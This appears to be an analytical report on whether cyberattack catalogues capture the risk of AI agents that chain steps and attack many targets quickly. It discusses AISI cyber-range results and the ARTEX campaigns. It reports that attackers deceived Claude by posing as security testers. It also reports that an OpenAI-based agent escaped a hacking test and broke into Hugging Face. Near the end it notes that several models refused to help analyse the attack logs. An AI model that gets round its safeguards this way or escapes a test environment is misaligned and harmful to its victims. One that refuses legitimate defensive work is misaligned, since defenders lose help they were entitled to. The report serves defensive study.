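9. exploitation of people's trust in the agent;
10. rogue agents.

The OWASP list mixes attackers' acts, such as changing an agent's goal, with design weaknesses, such as insecure communication, and ways for harm to spread, such as a cascade, in which one failure leads to the next. This mixture makes counting entries awkward, but it lets OWASP include problems that a list of attackers' acts has to leave out. OWASP also advises developers to give an agent no more autonomy than its job needs. This treats autonomy as a design choice, and the list has no scale for recording how much autonomy a given agent has.

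The MIT AI Risk Repository is broader still, covering risks as varied as discrimination and job loss. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built the first version by searching for published lists of AI risks and extracting 777 risks from 43 of them. They sorted the risks by subject and by three aspects of their cause: the entity responsible (human, AI or other), the intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and the timing (before or after deployment). In 2025 the maintainers added a category for risks from several agents interacting, such as collusion.

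| Catalogue | What an entry describes | Role of the AI | How entries get in | Order, pace and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | An attacker's act | The attacker's tool; since version 20, also a target | MITRE adds what it has evidence of real attackers doing | No fields; campaign pages can describe them in prose |
| ATLAS | An attacker's act against an AI system | Mainly the target; a hijacked agent becomes a tool | Research, demonstrations or real attacks, with a maturity level | No fields; case studies can describe them in prose |
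| OWASP agentic list | A class of risk in an application | Target or source of harm | Expert working group and review | Cascades are an entry; autonomy appears in the design advice |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | A risk that somebody has published | Tool or source of harm, depending on the risk | Literature search | Human or AI cause, before or after deployment; no pace or degree of autonomy |

None of the four catalogues fits GTG-1002's agent well. An analyst can use ATT&CK to list its 30 techniques, as for a human team. ATLAS covers how the attackers deceived Claude about who they were, since that was an attack on an AI system, but their targets, about thirty organisations, were mostly not AI systems. OWASP's list is for defending one's own agent, and this one belonged to the attackers. MIT's scheme would classify the campaign as an intentional act by humans, which is reasonable because people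 chose the targets and approved the thefts. But the entity field takes only one answer, so the entry would not show that Claude did most of the work in between.

### Harm without an attacker

Now suppose nobody attacks the insurer. A manager asks the agent to close duplicate claims, and it closes 4,000 genuine claims. Customers go unpaid, and the staff need weeks to work out which claims to reopen.

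MITRE built both of its catalogues around an adversary, so neither has a suitable entry for this incident. ATT&CK's entries for damaging data cover damage that someone intended. An analyst might still use one, since the records changed in much the same way as if a saboteur had altered them. The insurer would then look for an intruder instead of asking why the agent took the claims for duplicates and why it could close 4,000 of them before anybody noticed.

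OWASP's list partly covers the case. Its tool misuse entry applies to misuse caused by an ambiguous instruction as well as by an attack, and its cascade entry would also apply if the closed claims had led a payments agent to make further mistakes. "Rogue agents" fits less well, because this agent was trying to do its job. The case fits most clearly in MIT's repository, as unintentional harm by an AI after deployment, but that label is so broad that it would also cover a single letter filed under the wrong customer.

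If an incident has no attacker, its set of ATT&CK techniques *T(x)* is empty, so an action-level measure built on ATT&CK gives every such incident the same value, *f*(∅). A misfiled letter and 4,000 unpaid claims get the same score, which is a ranking failure. If the measure adds up weights, that score is zero. The average harm of these incidents is above zero, so this is also an undercount, whether or not agents are more dangerous than people. It is the clearest undercount considered so far, though perhaps the least important in practice, because nobody seems to be using ATT&CK to score accidents.

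Governments have started to treat incidents in which AI agents depart from their operators' control as a separate category. On 16 October 2026 three American agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published joint guidance on them. 三村 (2026), in *米NIST・NSA・CISA、暴走するAIエージェントの事故対応指針を公表 監視・緊急停止・証拠保全など10項目*, reports that the guidance lists ten practices, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting. They include giving agents only the access they need, preserving logs, providing an emergency stop and setting conditions for restarting an agent.

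This is advice, and it does not classify what went wrong. But to follow it, an organisation would have to know things that no ATT&CK list contains, such as what the agent had access to and whether anyone could stop it. In the insurer's case, those facts matter more than the name of the act, closing a claim, which the agent did correctly every day.

### Whether the fault lies in the counting

MITRE's defenders can answer much of this by pointing out that ATT&CK's designers never offered it as a measure of risk, so an analyst who gets a silly ranking by counting techniques has misused it.

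This is right as a defence of ATT&CK, and the catalogue's history supports it. Under version 18, an intruder who hid his malware and switched off the security software was using one tactic, Defense Evasion. Under version 19, the same acts count as two tactics. Similarly, an attacker who uses both direct and indirect prompt injection is using two techniques according to ATT&CK but two variants of one technique according to ATLAS. MITRE draws these distinctions to make the lists convenient to use, and the counts change when it redraws them. They were therefore a poor measure of danger even before AI agents existed.

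Adding an entry for orchestration would also barely change the count. GTG-1002 would go from 30 techniques to 31 and still rank below an attacker with 32. The entry would help only if analysts weighted it heavily, and they would have to base that weight on evidence outside the catalogue.

Measuring technique coverage is a more defensible use of the list, but it has a related limit. Feffer's fractions are less misleading than the green squares on a heatmap, but both describe only the defender. A team that could detect every form of all ten techniques in operations A and B, the imaginary human-run and agent-run intrusions, would have a fully green chart against both. The chart would not show how fast the intruder works or how fast the team responds, which determine whether an alert reaches a person before the records are stolen.

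The objection is weaker against the charge of a coverage gap, because that charge does not depend on counting. What people record about an incident limits what anyone can learn from it later. Verizon could report which techniques attackers most often used Claude for because Anthropic had coded the accounts by technique. ATT&CK had no code for how many steps an attacker's agent took between approvals. If Anthropic had also coded that number for each attacker and published the result, outsiders could have checked whether more steps went with greater harm.

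The campaign pages could only partly make up for this. An analyst could read all 57 of version 20's campaigns for company networks in a few days and note who or what directed each one. But MITRE adds a campaign when somebody has published a good account of it, so failed and unremarkable attacks are likely to be missing. The analyst would find a handful of successful attacks run by agents but wouldn't know how many others had failed.

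## Chaining steps into a whole attack

Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's danger to chaining, which means using the result of one step to carry out the next. At the accounts clerk's firm, the attacker used the false invoice to get a password, then used the password to log in. An attacker who sends a false invoice to one company, scans another's website and writes malware that he never uses has three techniques on his list, but he has not chained them, because none depended on the others.

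Nearly all the harm at the clerk's firm came at the end. Suppose losing the customer records costs the firm $1 million, while cleaning up after an intruder who completes only the first five steps costs $20,000. A measure that adds up fixed weights has to give the sixth technique, copying data out, a weight of $980,000, even when the intruder copies out an empty folder.

An action-level measure doesn't have to add up a weight for each technique, though. It could assign $1 million when all six techniques appear together, $20,000 for the first five and nothing for the sixth alone. It could therefore account for harm that builds up along a chain, which a sum of weights can't. But the list of techniques can be the same whether or not they were linked in one attack. A banned Claude user who asked for code for all six and attacked nobody would have the same list as the man who robbed the firm.

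### The arithmetic of ten steps

Operation B, the imaginary agent-run intrusion, has ten steps, and at each company the agent gets the records only if all ten succeed. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰, which is about 35% when *p* is 90% and about 90% when *p* is 99%.

A single retry per step can close that gap. If a step fails 10% of the time and the agent can retry it once with the same chance of success, both tries fail only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). This raises the whole attack's chance of success from 35% to 90%, although the agent is no better at hacking. Over 32 steps, the chance rises from 3% to 72%.

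People can retry too, so the arithmetic alone is no reason to think agents are more dangerous than people. But it does show that retrying, which isn't recorded in a list of distinct techniques, can matter as much as skill.

If the steps of an attack are not independent, ten steps that each succeed at 90% of companies can make up an attack that succeeds at anywhere from 0 to 90% of them. The figure is 90% if the same tenth of companies stops every step, and 0 if each step fails at a different tenth. Real companies are probably closer to the first case, since one that is slow to install updates is often careless with passwords as well.

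Retries also help only if the second try has a fresh chance of succeeding, and an agent that fails because it doesn't know how to do something will usually fail again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested longer attempts and found that success on hacking tasks rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of tokens the model can use (the pieces of text it reads and writes) doubles. AISI also reports that ten times as many tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, a far smaller gain than the one in the ten-step example.

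The agent must also notice when a step has failed. This is easier in hacking because a password either works or it doesn't. The Decoder's report on AISI's research notes that extra computing power helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by testing an exploit. Even so, some of the passwords Claude reported to GTG-1002's operators did not work.

Finally, the example assumes defenders do not notice failed attempts. If a defender spots half of them and shuts the agent out each time, a step succeeds 94.5% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9) and the whole attack 57% of the time. If the defender spots every failure, the agent can never retry, and the whole attack's success rate falls back to 35%.

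### Attack graphs

Security researchers have recorded links between steps since the 1990s. An attack graph is a diagram of how the weaknesses in a network combine. One common form shows conditions, such as "the attacker can log in as the clerk", and actions, such as reading a stored password. Arrows lead from the conditions an action needs to the action, and from there to the conditions it creates. An attack is a path along the arrows from the attacker's starting position to his goal.

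Suppose two firms have identical lists of weaknesses. In both, staff fall for false invoices and somebody has left an administrator's password in a file. At the first firm, the clerk can log in to the computer that holds the file, but at the second she can't reach it. Only the first firm's graph therefore has a route from the invoice to the file server.

The same device works for describing an attack afterwards. Let *E(x)* be the set of arrows between the steps of operation *x*. A measure that uses both *T(x)* and *E(x)* can give different values to two operations with the same techniques. Every entry in the graph could be an existing ATT&CK technique, so the part of premise 2 that concerns order doesn't require a new kind of entry. An analyst would also learn more from the arrows, which would record which step led to which, than from the orchestration entry that Guru and colleagues want,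 which would record only that an AI model had linked the steps.

Attack graphs have drawbacks of their own. A graph with a node for every possible state of the network grows exponentially, so 30 true-or-false conditions produce more than a billion states. Later methods avoid this by assuming that an attacker never loses access, which lets each condition appear only once. That assumption fails if a defender changes a password during the attack. A graph drawn in advance also contains only the weaknesses its creators know about, and it doesn't show whether a person or an agent made the decisions.

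Some tests of AI models already use this idea. Irregular, a company that measures models' hacking ability, built *CyScenarioBench* on attack trees, which are closely related to attack graphs. The trees record what each step requires and which other steps it depends on, so testers can follow a model through a branching operation.

### AISI's simulated networks

AISI tests whether models can chain steps on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, with weaknesses that AISI arranged in sequence. The model starts with access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

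In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Nobody defended the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI drew no conclusion about whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended one.

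A newer version of Mythos Preview did better a month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Attempts that finished the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
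| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the newer Mythos Preview's six successes may be partly due to luck.

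The results also show that the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but models took longer to solve it than The Last Ones, which has 32. Steps within a range also appear to differ in difficulty. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model that finishes 30% of the time would have about a 96% chance of completing each step, and its failed attempts would stop after 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts stopped after about 18 on average. Seven attempts are too few to be sure, but the results fit a range with a few hard steps late on better than one with 32 equally hard steps.

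Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the main difference from The Last Ones is that AISI planted no route for the models to find, so there was no set sequence of steps to complete.

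Both of OpenAI's Astra models solved it in every run that finished. With twelve successes out of twelve, a true success rate below about 78% is unlikely. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but in effect they started with a foothold. The network had automated defences but no security team to respond to alarms. It was also smaller than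 most company networks, with no real users or cloud systems, which left less to search but fewer ways in.

Even with those conditions, the results are strong evidence that AI agents can complete a long attack. In April, the best model completed a planted route through a weakly defended network less than half the time. In AISI's new tests in November, two models could reliably find their own way through a hardened network.

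### Did tests of single skills predict this?

AISI also gives models narrow tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a web application. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. If scores on these tasks predicted results on the ranges, a list of a model's skills would be nearly enough to judge what it could do to a whole network.

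Scores on narrow tasks predicted the general direction better than they predicted how far a particular model would get. Models that did better on narrow tasks mostly went further on the ranges, and both kinds of score rose quickly during 2026. But UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, about the same as Opus 4.6 and two OpenAI models. On The Last Ones, it got six steps further than Opus 4.6 on average. Apprentice-level tasks are easy for models this strong, though, so their scores on them were unlikely to differ much.

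Scores on harder tasks did not show which model would complete a whole attack more often either. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, but GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. (AISI later gave GPT-5.5's result as three of ten.) Both differences are small enough to be chance.

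The best evidence that scores on narrow tasks can overstate a model's ability to chain steps comes from models whose weights anyone can download. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks at every level of difficulty. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but fell behind the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

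AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also points out that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for one particular step, or because it can't plan and keep going over a long operation. Only the second is a failure of chaining. If GLM-5.2 stalled because it couldn't do what came after step 11, a more complete set of narrow tasks might have predicted the stall.

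Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* offers a similar comparison from outside government. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 single tasks at least once but averaged 59% on scenarios that run from start to finish. These two figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. A model that succeeded on only one try in five would still solve about 20 of 22 tasks at least once if it had ten tries at each.

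Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier OpenAI model, is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% on the same scenarios, roughly half of GPT-6 Astra's score. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded eleven times out of eleven. This fits the arithmetic of long chains, where a modest improvement at each step can turn an attack that nearly always fails into one that nearly always works. But Zero Energy also required original research, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have lacked only that ability. AISI adds that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

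Irregular argues that tests of single tasks "conceal these integration failures and therefore underestimate operational risk". That seems backwards for the models it has in mind. If a model can do each task but can't chain them together, as with GLM-5.2, its task scores overstate the danger. The same scores would understate the danger of a model that is unusually good at planning and recovering from mistakes. Since the scores can err either way, these tests are better evidence of misranking than of undercounting.

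These results also don't directly show that lists of techniques fail, because a skill score measures how well a model performs a technique, while a list records only that the technique occurred. On The Last Ones, an attempt that reaches step 32 will usually involve more techniques than one that stalls at step 11, so even a plain count would rank the two correctly. To show that a count can rank attempts wrongly, AISI would have to publish the techniques used in each attempt and find a failed attempt with as long a list as a successful one. Models try many things that don't work, so such attempts probably exist.

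AI developers already treat chaining as a danger in its own right. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, especially on the second condition.

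### Harmless steps and harmful wholes

Somebody who judged GTG-1002's small, legitimate-looking tasks one at a time could have been right about nearly every task and wrong about the campaign.

Defenders inside a company face the same difficulty. Employees search shared folders, compress files and upload files every day, and a thief may do all three. Suppose each act occurs independently in 5% of working sessions. An alert on any one of them would flag about 14% of sessions, far too many to investigate, while an alert that requires all three would flag one in 8,000.

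In practice the acts are related, because a technician making a backup does all three. An analyst can narrow down the explanations by checking whether the steps were linked, for instance whether the employee uploaded the files he had compressed, and where he sent them. Splunk's rule for Volt Typhoon raises an alert only when several techniques appear together, but it does not check whether one led to another.

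Judging steps one at a time can also make innocent work look criminal. A security tester hired by a company to break into its network will steal passwords and move between machines, but the operation as a whole is harmless. GTG-1002's attackers exploited this by telling Claude that they were testers. So context can mislead as well as help, particularly when the attacker supplies it.

### Breaking a link

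Defenders have a good reply to worries about chaining. If every step depends on the one before, they can stop the attack by stopping any single step, and a catalogue helps them stop individual techniques.

An attack that needs ten independent steps, each 99% likely to succeed, has about a 90% chance of success. If a defender cuts one step's chance to 50%, the attack's chance falls to 46%. Longer chains also give defenders more opportunities to detect the attack. If each step carries an independent 20% risk of detection, defenders will detect a ten-step attack 89% of the time.

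*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's observation that none of the weaknesses in a recent wave of agent-run attacks was new. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes AI models that reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. A company that had dealt with those passwords would have stopped the model at the first step, however well it could plan the rest.

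But blocking any one link stops an attack only when the attacker has one route. If a network has three separate ways in and each independently works half the time, an agent that tries all three gets in 87.5% of the time. Blocking one of them lowers that only to 75%. Defenders have to find steps that every route passes through. A list of techniques doesn't show which steps those are, but an attack graph does if it includes all the routes. Including them all may be hard. Zero Energy's builders followed many standard defensive practices and planted no routes, yet the Astra models found some, although there was no security team to stop them.

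*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that existing tests of AI hacking don't help defenders decide where to concentrate their efforts. It proposes examining the whole attack chain to find out which phases AI affects and where a targeted defence would help. Defenders would still act on individual techniques, but they would choose which ones based on their place in the chain.

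The reply therefore gives strong reason to organise security around individual techniques, but only weak reason to measure danger that way. A catalogue can help a company block password theft without showing whether an attacker who steals passwords is likely to reach the customer records.

Where the chain breaks matters too, because whatever the attacker has already gained may stay in place. If a company stops an intruder at the ninth of ten steps but doesn't undo the first eight, the next intruder has only two steps left. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which one AI model used progress a different model had made earlier, which saved time and money. RAND warns that agents could do the same wherever a company has only partly cleaned up after a break-in.

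## Speed and the number of targets

To stop an attack partway, defenders have to cut the attacker off before he moves on. Breakout time is the time between an attacker's first access to a network and his reaching another system inside it. Response time is the time from the start of an attack until the defenders cut him off, including the time they take to notice him. Targets per operator, the number of organisations that one person attacks in a given period, is a separate figure, because an attacker can be slow inside every network and still attack hundreds of them.

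### The race inside one network

Operations A and B set out to use the same ten techniques. Suppose the human team in A takes three hours over each of its ten steps, or thirty hours in all. The agent in B takes three minutes a step, so it finishes with each company in thirty minutes. If defenders respond four hours after an attack begins, they interrupt A in its second step but reach B's victims three and a half hours after the records were taken.

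(Starting the clock at step one is generous to the defenders, because the attacker studies the target and sets up his servers outside its network. If the clock starts when he gets in, four hours later A is in its fifth step and B has still finished.)

Once defenders have interrupted A, though, an analyst would find two techniques for A and ten for B, so a plain count would correctly rank B higher. The count fails when an analyst uses it to predict what an attacker could do, or to compare two attacks that both ran to completion.

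Operation A is also slow by the standards of real criminals. A's team needs 15 hours from getting in to reaching another machine, and B's agent needs 15 minutes. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells software for detecting and stopping intrusions, put the average for this interval, known as breakout time, at 29 minutes in criminal intrusions in 2025. It describes this as a 65% increase in speed on 2024, which implies about 48 minutes then. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the fastest breakout took 27 seconds and that in another case the attacker began taking data within four minutes of getting in.

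A gang that took 29 minutes over those five steps would, at the same pace, finish all ten in 58 minutes. Defenders who need four hours would miss it too, so an agent's extra speed gains almost nothing against them.

Real response times vary. If defenders are equally likely to catch the attacker in any minute, and take an average time *R* to do so, an attack that needs time *T* finishes with probability *e*^(−*T*/*R*).

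| Attack | Time for ten steps | Chance of finishing if defenders average 4 hours | Chance of finishing if they average 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation A | 30 hours | 0.06% | Practically none |
| Criminals at the average pace for 2025 | 58 minutes | 79% | 14% |
| Operation B, at each company | 30 minutes | 88% | 37% |

An AI agent's advantage over ordinary criminals is small against slow defenders but grows as defenders respond faster. A company that has worked hard to respond within half an hour therefore has the most to lose from faster attackers.

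CrowdStrike's 29-minute average covers criminals in general, so it doesn't show that agents are faster than people. The company links the fall in the average to AI, but scripts and stolen passwords also save time. The average also leaves out intruders who were stopped before reaching a second system. They were probably slower, so attackers as a whole may be slower than the average suggests.

### Thirty companies at once

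Speed and the number of targets are easy to confuse because agents offer both. Suppose B's agent worked at A's pace but attacked all thirty companies at once. Every company's defenders would interrupt it in the second step, and the attacker would get nothing. A fast agent with one target would get him one company's records.

If the chance of success per company is the same for both operations, the expected number of breaches is the number of targets times that chance. At 10%, the expected number is 0.1 for A and three for B. If the companies' defences are independent, B has a 96% chance of breaching at least one. If all thirty rely on the same software, so that either all are breached or none are, B has a 10% chance of breaching all thirty and otherwise breaches none. The expected number is three in both cases, but an insurer covering all thirty would much prefer independent defences.

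A less skilled attacker can also be more dangerous than a skilled one if it attacks enough targets. An agent with a 1% chance of breaching each of thirty companies would average 0.3 breaches, three times as many as A. Premise 4, that agents tend to do more harm than people with the same techniques, could therefore be true of whole operations even if agents are worse than people at breaking into any particular company.

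But attackers don't need an agent to reach many targets. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes Bissa Scanner, a platform that had compromised more than 900 systems. Its operator used Claude to troubleshoot the scanner and pick out the most valuable victims, while the scanner itself broke into the systems. After the break-in, an agent can work out what each network contains and where to go next, which a person can't do for hundreds of networks.

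Attacking many companies at once can also slow the defenders down. Suppose all thirty victims call the same response firm, which can handle five at a time and needs four hours for each group. The last five are safe only after 24 hours. Even an attacker working at A's pace would have finished eight steps by then.

Something like this queue may already exist. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) relays an NBC News report that responders had turned away some organisations seeking emergency help. The executives describing the strain work for firms that sell such help, and a shortage of responders isn't proof that AI agents are the cause.

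### ARTEX and similar frameworks

The clearest evidence about the number of targets comes from agentic offensive frameworks, ready-made software that lets an AI model carry out an attack from a goal written in ordinary language. The best known is ARTEX, which its developer released in July 2026 for authorised security testing and withdrew in October after reports of abuse, though copies still circulate. Vehent (2026) points out in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that the recent campaigns used mid-tier models and no previously unknown flaws, and attributes their scale to an orchestration framework that automated old techniques.

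On 13 November, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warned that some ARTEX intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI takes that figure from an outside source. It isn't comparable with CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, because it includes time before the attacker gets in and ends at a different point. It also covers only some intrusions, which may well be the fastest.

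The same alert shows how speed is lost when analysts translate an attack into ATT&CK. A table in the alert lists ARTEX's actions beside the matching techniques. The actions include checks on stolen cloud credentials that took less than a second, and a search that listed more than 110,000 entries in an organisation's directory. The matching techniques, such as Cloud Service Discovery, would be the same if a person had spent a week on the work.

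*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises the findings of CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (29 October 2026) on a China-linked group. One operator directed attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, stepping in at decision points while the agents did most of the work. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of the organisations. According to press comments cited by Trent, there was at least moderately convincing evidence of intrusion at about 70% of the targets. The success rate was therefore between 4.5% and 70%, or between nine and about 140 breaches. That range is too wide to tell how the agents compared with a human team at each target.

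Trent also reports more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with at most about 40 for a person typing. If that is the rate for the whole campaign, it is much better evidence that one operator could handle many targets than that the attack on any one network was fast. Spread over thirty simultaneous attacks, it comes to about 50 commands an hour each, barely faster than a person.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published a day later, gives advice on what it calls "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". Google wrote it with Mandiant, its business that sells incident-response services. In September, the Threat Intelligence Group had said the more advanced attackers were only beginning to move from simple prompting to agents.

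That earlier research included a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers compromised a cloud resource, then planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. CyberInsider reports that Google drew on Mandiant's investigations, its own tracking of attackers and activity that its platforms detected. Some of those six hours went on preparation, before most victims had anything to notice. Saving time on preparation lets an attacker run more campaigns, but doesn't help them act faster than the defenders inside any one network.

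The NCSC, which has no security product to promote, describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September in its advice of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin reports that the agency judges that the frameworks work faster than human attackers who don't use them, search more exhaustively, learn at once from failures and cost little to run at scale. The agency based these judgements on incidents, and Martin reports no measured times to support them.

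### Nine agencies in Mexico

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Nearly all the public figures come from the security firm Gambit Security, which investigated the breach using materials recovered from the attacker's servers. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* states that 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands executed by AI in 34 sessions. Claude Code generated and ran about 75% of the remote commands.

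Gambit's technical report of April 2026 attributes the campaign to one operator, but in March the firm had described a small group, probably of fewer than five people. The campaign reached nine agencies, which is nine per person if one operator ran it but a little over two if four people did. According to VPNCentral, Mexican authorities had not publicly confirmed the attack as of March.

One person could also have typed all 5,317 commands. At 40 an hour, that would take 133 hours, or a little over three working weeks, and the campaign lasted about seven. Reading the stolen material would have been harder. The attacker passed data from 305 servers through OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports, or more than fifty a day. AI probably widened this operation more by processing data and supplying knowledge than by entering commands quickly.

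Seven weeks would have been plenty of time for anyone who could respond within hours, so the breach does not look like one that slightly faster defenders would have stopped. An intruder's speed hardly matters if nobody notices the intrusion. Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products, notes that victims' defences exposed none of the operations in its digest, all of which came to light through attackers' own mistakes or monitoring by AI providers.

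### Hugging Face's long weekend

In July 2026 an agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent framework that moved through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. The agent turned out to run on OpenAI models and to have escaped from a test of their hacking ability (Stokel-Walker, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

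Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to InfoQ (2026). HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, says the campaign lasted about 108 hours. That is about 163 actions an hour, roughly four times the maximum for a person typing commands, if an action is comparable to a command.

Yet the whole campaign took four and a half days. An agent can act quickly and still take a long time, because many of its actions may fail or do nothing to advance the attack. Defenders who responded within four hours would have had plenty of time to interrupt it.

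The number of targets per operator cannot be calculated here because there were no operators to divide by. TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, an opinion piece by a consultant at the security company Trend Micro, stresses that nobody was typing commands or deciding what to try next. For agents like this one, the useful figure is how many attacks the available computing power can sustain.

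### Familiar defences, only faster

The NCSC argues that ordinary security is still useful against fast attacks, and that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Prevention has a great advantage over response because the defender doesn't have to keep up with the attacker. If a company has already changed a stolen password, the old one won't work whether the attacker tries it once an hour or a thousand times an hour.

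Exhaustive search does raise the standard that prevention has to meet, though. Suppose a company has 10,000 places where somebody might have left a password, and has secured all but one. A person checking 40 an hour needs 250 hours to try them all and will probably give up first. An agent checking 1,500 an hour needs less than seven. Securing 99.99% of the places used to leave a company fairly safe, but an agent is much more likely to find the one that the company missed.

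Some familiar defences also still work but must now be applied faster. Check Point Research describes a software flaw that attackers exploited within 12 hours of its publication, even though no attack code was public. On 1 December the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A company that installs updates once a month is patching far too slowly.

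Automated defences can meet some of these deadlines. The FBI reports that security software blocked ARTEX's attempts to reach the servers that control a network's accounts. Trent describes an operator who told his agents to look for machines without CrowdStrike's software, which suggests he expected it to cause trouble. However, that story comes from CrowdStrike, which sells the software. The frameworks are also noisy, which gives automated tools plenty to react to, but this is little help to a company whose alerts go unread until morning.

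Automatic responses are riskier when an alert might be wrong, because a false alarm stops people from working. Attackers have less to lose from a wrong guess, since they can just try again. Take the company whose employees search, compress and upload files, each independently in 5% of sessions. If it has 8,000 sessions a day and locks out every session that includes any of these acts, it will lock out about 1,140 innocent ones. If it waits for all three, it will lock out about one, but a thief will already have started uploading.

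NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* likewise warns that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. Martin reports that David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, considers autonomous AI defences not yet mature enough to rely on. According to TechRadar, when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, several leading models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from taking part in one. The company used GLM-5.2, an open model, instead.

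The NCSC's advice is probably right for most organisations, and fixing exposed passwords will do them more good than worrying about machine speed. But the advice is much weaker as an objection to measuring speed, because anyone who recommends automating defences so that they keep up accepts that speed changes expected harm, which is part of premise 3.

### An act, an operation or an agent

An analyst could record how long each act took, but "stole passwords in three minutes" means little unless the reader also knows what happened next and when anybody noticed. The race between attacker and defender depends on how long the whole operation takes to reach its goal, and that depends partly on the victim's network. The same framework might need three hours at one company and three days at another.

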